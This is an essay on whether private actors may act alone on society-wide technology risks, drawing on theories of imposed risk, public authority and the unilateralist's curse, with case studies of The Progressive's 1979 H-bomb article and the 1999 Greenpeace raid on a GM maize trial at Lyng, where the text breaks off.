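# The legitimacy of private actors acting alone on society-wide technology risks

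## What it means to act alone on a shared risk, and how legitimacy is tested

Some technologies put whole populations at risk, and a private actor can often decide alone whether to build them, block them or tell the world how they work. A private actor is a person, company or group with no public office or public mandate. It acts unilaterally when it follows its own judgement without the agreement of others who are affected or who could have acted in its place. A risk is society-wide when it falls on a whole population and individuals cannot opt out. Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of legitimacy, the right to make a decision for other people. The disputes include an American magazine's plan in 1979 to print the design of the hydrogen bomb, the destruction of genetically modified crop trials, and companies' plans to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They also include the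 arguments of 2026 over artificial intelligence (AI), in which companies, their employees and protesters have each acted without a public mandate.

### Four questions about one act

In a hypothetical case, a private laboratory has engineered a soil bacterium that lets wheat and rice draw nitrogen from the air. If it works, farmers everywhere will need far less fertiliser and food will become cheaper. But the laboratory's scientists estimate a roughly 1% chance that the bacterium will crowd out other soil life and reduce harvests for decades. Wind and water would spread it everywhere from a single field, and nobody knows how to recall it. The director thinks the likely benefits justify the risk and wants to release it next week.

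The release may well be lawful, since legislators seldom write rules for organisms that do not exist yet. Only the outcome will show whether it is beneficial, but whether it is justified depends on the reasons the director has beforehand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, engineers send a very heavy load over an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. The result is fine, but few people would call the decision right. Even with excellent reasons, the director could still lack the right to decide for everyone who eats wheat or rice, just as a stranger who knows better than you how to spend your savings has no right to spend them.

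Whether an act is lawful, whether there are good reasons for it, and whether the actor has the right to decide are separate questions. People who engage in civil disobedience, which is public and conscientious law-breaking meant to change a law or policy, act unlawfully but may have good reasons. Similarly, a company's compliance with every law does not settle whether it has the right to decide.

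Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sorts the moral questions about power in a similar way. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that it should be used for a good end (the "what"), by a proper procedure (the "how") and by someone entitled to it (the "who"). He calls the procedural part "legitimacy" and the entitlement "authority", though in ordinary political talk "legitimacy" covers both. His strictest requirements apply to those who govern, meaning those who settle and enforce an institution's norms. The director does not govern anyone, but Lazar thinks that all power over others raises the three questions, and that they become harder to answer as the stakes rise.

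Some philosophers think there is no separate question of who may exercise power, because anyone who will use it wisely is entitled to it. Lazar disagrees. He argues that using power well may give someone a strong claim to it, but that the wider political community still has to license them. If competence were enough, a laboratory that judged the risks correctly would have the right to release a technology, and nobody else would have grounds to complain.

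Standing is a narrower notion. It is whatever entitles a particular person or group, rather than somebody else, to act or to object. Lazar's argument implies that people can have standing to object to an act that does them no harm. If the release goes well and a farmer's harvest doubles, the farmer may have no personal complaint, but the public still has one, because the director took a decision that belonged to the public. Standing to act is harder to establish. The laboratory is able to release the bacterium because it made it, but that ability does not by itself entitle the laboratory to do so.

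### Consent and imposed risk

The most direct objection to releasing the bacterium is that the people who will live with it never consented. But a strict rule against imposing risk without consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies, so under such a rule any resident could forbid the drive.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had particular reason to worry about this, since his theory starts from strong individual rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why a society should not prohibit every act that may cross another person's boundaries without prior consent. Part of his answer is practical. Sometimes nobody can know in advance who the victim will be, and sometimes finding and bargaining with the possible victims would cost more than the act is worth. The deeper question of principle is how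 small the probability of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it stops violating rights.

One possible answer is that an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed threshold. Nozick points out that the natural-rights tradition counts stealing even a penny as a violation, so the threshold would have to be tiny, and a great many ordinary activities might then count as violations too. If the threshold were higher but stealing a penny still counted as a violation, the theory would condemn a certain loss of one penny while permitting gambles with a larger expected loss. Nozick found no principled way to set the threshold.

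Later writers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways a defender of rights could escape it, by introducing a threshold after all or by giving up the claim that rights are absolute. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) make the problem worse in *The paralysis argument*. They argue that everyday actions have large and unforeseeable long-run effects, so standard constraints on doing harm imply, absurdly, that people should try to do as little as possible.

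Adding up expected costs and benefits avoids the paralysis, but it can favour the risk of a larger disaster. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005. Someone who values every death equally and maximises expected value must therefore prefer the second risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against the method, because it rules out the common and reasonable wish to take special care over large disasters. Many critics of society-wide risks appeal to this kind of caution.

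Nozick also considers permitting a risky act on condition that the actor compensates either the people it harms or everyone it exposes. He discusses a proposal by Charles Fried, under which people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, each gaining the freedom he grants to the rest. Nozick thinks this might be the best practical arrangement, though not an entirely fair one, because a child who dies from such a risk never gets to impose any. None of these schemes fits the bacterium well. No laboratory could compensate people for decades of lost harvests, and paying everyone exposed would mean billions of payments.

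Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, based a criterion for acceptable risk on this idea of exchange. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. Others may still expose someone to a risk if they do so within a fair system of shared risks from which that person benefits too. For example, I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine. In a complex society, the exchange can extend to different kinds of risks and benefits.

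This requires more of the director than a good average result. She would have to show that the release is to the advantage of, for example, a subsistence farmer who never bought fertiliser and gains little from needing less of it. She would also have to accept the same terms for others. If her laboratory may release an organism with a one in a hundred chance of disaster, so may other laboratories. After a hundred independent releases at those odds, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A fair system of risk-taking needs rules about how many such risks a society will bear and who may take them, so a single release cannot be such a system by itself.

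The director might reply that everyone would have agreed if she had been able to ask, but philosophers who appeal to hypothetical agreement have reached different answers. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. In John Harsanyi's similar thought experiment, people know the odds of ending up in each position and choose the rules with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that ignorance of one's social position is quite unlike the uncertainty in a real decision about risk.

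### Who should have a say

Hansson's criterion also leaves open who may judge whether a system of risks is fair. A democratic answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and that without one they are likely to be subject to forces they barely control.

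It is hard to determine who is affected and should have a say. Suppose one town votes on whether to release the bacterium. Release would change everyone's soil, so foreigners are affected only if the town votes yes. Nobody can say who was entitled to vote until the vote is over, yet the result depends on who voted. Robert Goodin took up this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The rule he defends, restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), gives a say to everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". That includes nearly everyone alive, and Goodin accepts that in an ideal world, one worldwide electorate would vote on everything. He argues that including people with nothing at stake does little harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

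Goodin rejects the alternative of taking existing communities as given and asking only how they govern themselves. He thinks this view refutes itself, because a community could then be defined to exclude women or the working class, and nobody would have a democratic reason to give them the vote. He concedes that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and that it may even be wrong to strive for one in an imperfect world where people's concern for others is limited.

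*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises a different objection. It accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one but concludes that the principle, read that way, can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units. It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal say. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* notes that some defenders want each person's influence to be proportional to their stake, which would give a rice farmer more say than a city banker in decisions about the bacterium.

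In theory, the boundary problem matters least for society-wide risks, because there is little doubt about who is affected when an organism can reach every field. But the director has nowhere to take the question, because no existing institution is accountable to all of those people.

### Public authority and domination

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant approached the right to decide through property, with an argument that does not depend on counting interests. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) reconstructs it. A person who takes an unowned field on his own initiative puts everyone else under a new duty to keep off it, even while he is away. But people are equally free, and one person's will alone is not a law for anyone else. The new duty can bind others only if the taking also exercises a power that a public authority confers in everyone's name.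 Such an authority expresses what Kant calls an omnilateral will, the will of all, as opposed to the unilateral will of one person.

Two features of Kant's argument matter for technology. First, it does not assume that private people are selfish or ignorant; the problem would remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". An actor therefore cannot answer it by being decent, or by showing that everyone benefits, because on Kant's view others may not force you into an arrangement merely because you gain from it. Second, Kant rejects the idea that everyone must agree to each acquisition. That would give everyone a veto over everyone else's use of things, which is also why strict consent fails.

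Kant's argument about property applies to acts that impose new duties on other people, not to acts that only change their circumstances. The philosopher A. John Simmons had objected that people affect one another unilaterally all the time, for example by buying a rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the purchase disappoints the other collectors but gives them no new duty, because they already had to leave the stamp alone. Releasing a bacterium seems, at first, to change only people's circumstances, so the argument does not directly condemn it.

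Kant's argument applies at a different point. If the bacterium ruins land that people already own, they will say that the laboratory violated their rights, and the laboratory may deny it. Kant holds that such disputes must be settled by a standard other than one party's judgement. The director cannot decide alone what her neighbours must put up with, and an activist who breaks in and destroys the cultures cannot decide alone what the laboratory may do. I think this part of Kant's theory holds up best outside property law, because it limits people who build a technology and people who sabotage it in the same way. Kant's critics reply that the state also had founders, who imposed it on people who had not agreed.

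Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, thinks the power to interfere in someone's life at will is itself a wrong. A person subject to that power is dominated, even if nobody ever uses it. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master, who lives comfortably and is still unfree. By this measure, the laboratory dominates the world's farmers as long as its director can release the organism on her own authority, even if she decides not to. Lazar prefers to speak of reducing the risk of wrongful interference. He thinks that nobody can eliminate the possibility of such interference, and that trying to would be undesirable. His doubt has some force where dozens of laboratories could make the same organism. The more pressing worry there may be the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning agents can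 do it alone.

### The case for acting alone

Nozick, however, observes that an enormous number of actions raise the risk to others, and that a society that banned people from imposing any risk they could not pay for would fit badly with "a presumption in favor of liberty". An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban would greatly disadvantage him. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to forbid an action. Endörfer similarly concludes that outright prohibition of highly beneficial activities is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate for the harm is likely to be a large part of any workable compromise.

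The presumption protects the director less than it protects the driver, because Nozick's principle covers important activities that almost everyone engages in. He thinks that a factory's neighbors owe its owner no compensation for stopping him from using a dangerous process, just as people owe none to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. He admits that the line depends on how the activity is described, since running the factory is also "earning a living". Still, releasing a self-spreading organism is hard to describe as a normal part of most people's lives. People who want to block a technology can use the same examples to argue that they are defending themselves, but this argument requires the danger to be real, which is usually what is in dispute.

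A stronger case for acting alone is that the institutions that are supposed to decide can fail. A legislature may take years to write rules for an organism that a laboratory made in months. An industry may have captured its regulator, so that officials serve the firms they oversee. A national parliament answers to only one country, so even if it approved the bacterium after an exemplary debate, its decision would still be unilateral towards everybody abroad.

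Future people cannot vote. Goodin suggests that guardians could represent them, as guardians now represent children, if they know what future people's interests are and are willing to act on them. Parents may do this adequately for the next generation. The arrangement is less reliable for later generations, and companies or activists who claim to speak for people in the year 2300 have usually appointed themselves.

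These failings weaken the institutions' claim to decide, but they don't give the laboratory that claim. If a parliament has no right to settle the matter for farmers abroad, the director has none either. The failings can still justify acting without the right to decide, especially when waiting would itself settle the outcome. Lazar allows that a good enough end could make an unauthorised use of power permissible, but only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and even then some moral objection remains. Publishing a warning is easier to justify than releasing an organism, because other people can still decide what to do after a warning.

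### Six tests

These arguments yield six tests of legitimacy, though the tests are not a settled standard. Philosophers who think competence is sufficient would drop at least one of them. The tests also don't work as a checklist with a pass mark. For instance, hardly any society-wide risk will meet a strict test of consent, so the other tests matter more.

The tests of consent and authorisation come from the arguments about imposed risk and public authority, and the test of last resort comes from Lazar's condition on unauthorised power. Openness to challenge reflects his view that power-holders must face people who can contest their decisions and replace them, and Kant's point about judging one's own case. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* supports reversibility by treating it as wrong to risk a reparable harm larger than anyone could realistically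 repair. Lazar illustrates the need for publicity with an imagined town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lot and keeps no record. None of them can prove the appointment, so residents have no reason to obey them, and the attempt to give them authority fails.

An actor would pass each test as follows:

- Consent: the people exposed agreed with adequate information, or the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each of them.
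- Authorisation: an institution that answers to the people affected gave permission beforehand.
- Openness to challenge: those people can contest the decision before someone who is not a party to it, and can get it changed.
- Reversibility: somebody can halt the act and realistically repair the harm it may do.
- Last resort: the actor tried less intrusive ways of reaching the same end, or had good grounds to think that they would fail or come too late.
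- Publicity of reasons: the actor discloses who decided and why, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can check.

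## Publishing the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had written it for The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of 40,000 according to Time's *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"*. The editors planned to run it in their May issue, but the United States government persuaded a federal judge to stop them. The article appeared in November, after others had published so much on the subject that the government gave up trying to block it.

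### The article and its purpose

Morland worked from open sources. In a talk printed in the Cardozo Law Review, Morland (2005) describes reading encyclopedias, interviewing physicists and asking his question at a university seminar. The magazine gave him a $500 travel allowance, which he spent on official, unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. By December 1978, he had a drawing he thought was ready to publish.

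He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, and he hoped that a picture would make the bomb look like an industrial product instead of a mystery. He and the editors were confident that publication would do no harm, and they expected the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, to save them from severe punishment. They also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret.

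The editor, Erwin Knoll, told the court that the government's system of secrecy was oppressive and ineffective, and that national security lay in "informed public debate about issues which the people must decide". Morland said that if his information was not already public, it should be, so that ordinary citizens could form opinions about nuclear weapons. He was claiming that he would have been right to publish even a real secret, which went further than the defendants' legal argument that any diligent reader could already find the material.

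### The injunction

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) described how the dispute reached him. On 27 February, the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They replied that it contained secret data and asked him not to publish it. On 2 March, an official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication.

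The government did not have to prove that anyone had leaked the information. The Act restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it, and it forbids people to disclose it if they have reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Goodale (1979) explained the government's theory in *'Born Classified'*, a law column written during the case. Under this theory, such information is secret from the moment it exists, so a citizen who works out a design on his own may not tell anyone about it.

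American courts are very reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making in the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought Morland's article was different because the Pentagon Papers described past events and the government had given no convincing reason why printing them would do more than embarrass it. Congress had also passed a law specifically on weapons data.

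Judge Warren found that the article explained concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by helping it avoid some unsuccessful approaches. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. The defendants argued that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later. Judge Warren replied that time can matter a great deal, noting that Germany got its V-1 and V-2 weapons too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

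### Weighing the two errors

Judge Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, and as far as he knew it would be the first restraint of its kind in American history. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could correct the first mistake, but nobody could reverse the deaths caused by the second. He called this difference the "disparity of risk" and decided for the government.

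This comparison leaves out most of the probabilities. The harm Judge Warren found likely was that some country would build a hydrogen bomb sooner. For that to end in annihilation, the country would also have to want the bomb, have the industry to make it, save significant time by reading the article, and eventually use the weapon or provoke someone else to use one. Each of these requirements makes annihilation less likely. A court that compared only the worst outcomes could suppress almost any publication with a remote connection to mass death.

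His argument is stronger as a reason for delay. A court can later lift a preliminary injunction it issued by mistake, but a magazine cannot withdraw a design once foreign governments have read it. When only one of two possible mistakes is reversible, it makes sense to risk that one while the parties argue. This reasoning gets weaker the longer the restraint lasts, and a permanent ban would need evidence about how likely the harm was.

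Judge Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed because he wanted to connect each component to the company that made it. He says activists drove all the original contractors out of the business within a few years, and he credits citizens' free speech. But activists could have named the companies without explaining how the parts worked together, and he doesn't separate the article's effect from that of the wider protest movement.

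The Federation of American Scientists, a group that included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the two sides to settle out of court. Judge Warren offered them a panel of five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction on 26 March.

### How the information came out anyway

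The injunction bound only The Progressive and its staff, and did not stop others from researching hydrogen bombs. In May, a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on an open shelf in the library of the government laboratory at Los Alamos and mailed copies to newspapers. The government admitted that it had declassified two such reports by mistake. The defendants asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction because the information was already public.

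In June, Judge Warren refused, holding that a clerical error did not make the reports legally public. He also could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. He found the newspaper and magazine articles the defendants cited too speculative to compare with Morland's detailed account. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, officials classified his opinion and did not allow the defendants to read it. Morland and the editors had chosen not to seek security clearances, so they could not see their own lawyers' secret filings either.

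Meanwhile, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and listed published sources of information on the bomb. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described his own version of the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published that letter and others threatened to follow. The government abandoned the case. On 1 October 1979 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, so no higher court ruled on Judge Warren's reasoning.

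The lawsuit had also helped Morland find mistakes in his work. He realized from the proceedings and the press coverage that parts of his description were wrong, and he collected corrections while the injunction was in force. The Progressive printed the original article in November and a full page of corrections a month later. Officials were milder in a later dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) reports that the Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his book on the bomb's history, but did not try to compel him or block publication.

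The magazine meets some of the six tests of legitimacy better than others. Nobody had consented to a faster spread of hydrogen bombs, the responsible department had refused permission, and publication was irreversible. The editors did much better at explaining their reasons publicly, and they told the government their plans early enough for it to go to court. They then obeyed the injunction for six months, although Morland recalls that they had promised to defy the Supreme Court if they lost there. They did worst on the test of last resort, because they could have printed their criticism of secrecy and a description of the factory tours at once and left out the disputed passages, as insiders do when they warn the public without revealing secrets.

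### The unilateralist's curse

After reading the experts' affidavits, Judge Warren remarked that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite opinions on the case. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such disagreement is dangerous when any one person can act alone, and uses The Progressive as an example. By the paper's account, four governments were thought to know how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to tell. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without scrutiny, and that ending it justified helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb. Morland recalled that they expected no harm at all, which would make them even more optimistic than the paper suggests.

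A similar problem occurs in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field and each estimates how much oil is in the ground. The average estimate may be about right, but the company with the highest estimate makes the highest bid, so the winner tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Likewise, when any one of several people can publish a secret, the person with the most favorable view of publication decides for everyone.

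The philosophers' model has N agents, each of whom can carry out a project alone. The project's true value to the common good is V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each agent sees only an estimate, V* + d, where d is that agent's random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. An agent therefore carries out a harmful project when d is larger than −V*.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One agent then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is therefore:

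P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the project's true value is −1, each agent holds back with probability F(1), or about 0.84. A single agent therefore goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 50%. The table also covers a project that is twice as harmful.

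| Agents who can act alone | Chance that someone acts if V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

None of these agents is selfish or biased towards action. Each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimists' errors have no effect because the optimist can go ahead without them. Good intentions therefore don't protect a group against the curse. The table also shows that the problem is most common for projects that are only moderately harmful compared with the size of people's errors, since even the most optimistic agent will usually notice if a project is terrible.

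Bostrom and colleagues give a clearer example of harm than the magazine's article. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and this would have happened however many of his neighbours had considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

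The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because any one agent, called a spoiler, can prevent what the others want to do. If a valuable article, with a true value of +1, needs the approval of all ten reviewers, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 82%. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic view of the resolution's effects.

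In the model, giving many people the power to act leads to too many harmful projects, and giving many people a veto leads to too few good ones, because in both cases the person with the most extreme estimate decides. The model is therefore not an argument for caution as such.

### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act or obstruct alone, until the group as a whole is no longer expected to do too much or too little of either. They describe three ways to do this.

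The simplest approach is shared deliberation, in which the agents exchange their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may settle the disagreement, but it can be slow, and the agents may not know who the others are. Deliberation is especially difficult when the dispute is about releasing information, because people cannot fully discuss a secret without spreading it. When Day sent Morland's drawings to a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for comment, the professor passed them on to Washington. Judge Warren's mediation panel was an attempt at such deliberation among people with clearances.

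An agent can also discount her own estimate without talking to anyone. She asks what the project is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group, because her decision only makes a difference in that case. A careful bidder at an auction lowers her bid for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an agent acts on it, for projects whose true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates whose errors have the same standard deviation. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

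The higher threshold prevents many more mistakes than it causes. If four agents all use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them carries out a project worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. A project worth +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time. But to set the threshold, an agent has to know roughly how many others could act, which Morland could not have known. The philosophers also concede that people are poor at such calculations and that the value of real projects can rarely be expressed as a single number.

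The last method is for agents to keep their own opinions but defer in how they act. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote among those who could act, or imagine how such a vote would go. If five agents vote on a project worth −1, the chance that a majority wrongly approves it is only about 3%, compared with 58% if each of them decides alone. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after a February 1975 conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines.

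Deferring to the law would have meant that The Progressive obeyed the Atomic Energy Act. That would have settled the matter within the United States, but a scientist in another country with different laws could still have published the design. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

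The injunction shows that restraining one agent at a time helps little. While the magazine waited, the Argonne physicists, Hansen and several newspapers each decided to publish. Each could reason that the secret was already partly out and that one more disclosure would add little. That may well have been true by September, but only because others had reasoned the same way.

### Shared errors and selfish silence

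The numbers depend on the errors being independent. If all ten agents rely on the same report, a mistake in it will mislead all of them, so the chance that at least one acts wrongly stays at 16%, the same as for a single agent. In a close-knit profession, the curse is therefore weaker than the formula implies, but the group's agreement is also less informative.

Conformity works badly when a whole group is wrong together, because a vote cancels out individual errors but not an error that the voters share. If a shared mistake raises everyone's estimate by 1, a project worth −1 looks neutral on average. When five agents act alone, at least one will then go ahead 97% of the time. A majority vote reduces this to 50%, which is no better than asking one of them.

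In 1979, most of the people who knew the design worked for governments that had decided to keep it secret. They had similar training and employers, and they could lose their jobs or go to prison for disagreeing publicly. Their silence was therefore weaker evidence against publication than the same number of independent judgements would have been. Agreement within the magazine was also weaker evidence for publication, since Morland and his editors shared a cause and could reassure one another. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinions from the same guru, so the guru's view looks like a consensus even though only one person has thought about the matter.

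The model also assumes that everyone is trying to promote the common good. Another commenter on the forum argues that this assumption fails in some of the best-known examples of acting alone. It is also doubtful for the hydrogen bomb, because a government that has the bomb gains power when other countries lack it, and so has a reason to keep the secret whether or not secrecy is good for humanity. The four governments' silence therefore can't be treated simply as four estimates of the common good that the magazine ignored. This doesn't show that the magazine was right, but it makes the case a less exact illustration of the curse than Austin's rabbits.

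### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own principle. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries opposed them and whose institutions tried to stop them. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, most people with access to them presumably thought that he should not. If he had decided by imagining a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also discuss Galileo, whom the 2016 paper omits. They admit that the principle seems to imply he should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and they call this implication embarrassing.

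They offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, especially if the successes were fewer but more spectacular. Past societies may also have punished dissent so heavily that they had too little of it, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The 2013 version also considers that humanity may have been lucky, winning what was in effect one large bet on science and innovation, even if the bet was unwise at the time.

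These explanations lead to different advice. If the good record was luck, people should conform more. But if the curse offset an excessive fear of dissenting, and that fear still exists, removing the curse alone would make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think that modern science may have lost much of its old bias against independence, since it awards prizes for originality and for being first. That is plausible for a researcher who wants to publish a discovery, but less so for an official with a security clearance, who would lose their career by speaking out.

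*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, takes the historical objection further. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. The post argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It accepts that areas such as weapons technology need care, but says that people there already understand the harms and that well-meaning lone actors are at most a minor factor.

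The Progressive is a counterexample to that last claim. Morland and his editors were well-meaning people who shared weapons technology, and they disagreed with the government about the harm. The heroes in the post are also poor evidence about society-wide risks. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from murderous or enslaving regimes without exposing whole populations to a new danger. One reader of the post objects that lone action may have been good in the past but become much worse once technology can affect everyone irreversibly.

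Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that the argument is correct in theory but that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed. Negotiations between countries make governments share their estimates, even if the negotiators have never heard of the curse.

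Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so people's estimates of them vary widely. In the model, this means larger errors, so even a very harmful project may look good to somebody. He gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. He also mentions future artificial intelligence as a new and under-regulated technology that carries such risks.

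By this standard, the hydrogen bomb was not under-regulated in 1979. Congress had passed a strict law, and a court enforced it within days. The institutions still failed to contain the information, because they depended on everyone who could work out the design either not trying to or keeping it secret. Armstrong's reassurance holds for drugs, where a regulator can stop a product at several stages, but it is much weaker for information, because a single disclosure can make it public.

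### Error and the right to decide

The curse gives people who are about to act alone a reason to distrust their own judgement, even if they are honest and well informed. If others had the same opportunity and declined it, that is evidence against the project, and the evidence is stronger if they judged independently and had nothing to gain from declining. An editor in Knoll's position could take this into account and still publish, but he would need a better reason than his own confidence, such as evidence that those who kept silent were protecting themselves.

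Correcting the group's tendency to err would not settle whether he had the right to decide, because a procedure can do that and still give the people at risk no say. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could remove the curse by letting its tallest member decide for everyone. This works surprisingly well in their calculations because one person's errors are not biased towards action. But height does not give a person the right to decide whether other countries learn to build hydrogen bombs.

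Bostrom and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they ask who should vote. If two of three capable agents favour a project, a vote among the three approves it, even if the project would affect millions of other people and nearly all of them object. Bostrom and colleagues mention moral grounds for a wider vote but leave the question open. The answer could change the verdict on Ellsberg, since many members of the public might have supported the leak that his colleagues opposed.

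It might do the same for The Progressive. The government could point to a law that an elected Congress had passed, while Knoll could reply that voters cannot judge a policy that officials keep hidden from them. His reply is a good argument for publishing how many weapons the country has, what they cost and where companies build them. It is a weaker argument for publishing the design, because citizens can decide whether weapon designs should be secret without reading one. And neither Congress nor the magazine answered to people in other countries, who would also have had to live with any new hydrogen bombs.

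## Destroying genetically modified crop trials

On 26 July 1999, twenty-eight Greenpeace volunteers went onto a farm at Lyng, in Norfolk, England, and began cutting down a field of genetically modified (GM) maize to stop an experiment that officials had approved. Their leader was Lord Melchett, the environmental group's executive director and a former government minister, who also farmed in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted all of them.

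### The raid at Lyng

The farmer, William Brigham, was growing about six acres of the maize for the company AgrEvo, in what BBC News (2000) called a government-supervised experiment. The volunteers cut it with a motor mower and sealed the plants in bags. They meant to clear the whole field and deliver the crop to AgrEvo, but the police arrested them before they finished. The encyclopedia article *Greenpeace Lyng GM maize action* puts the damage to the crop at £650 to £750, and the damage that farmers did to Greenpeace's machinery in return at about £5,000. It also reports that Melchett had attended a public meeting about the trial and then written to ask Brigham to discontinue it.

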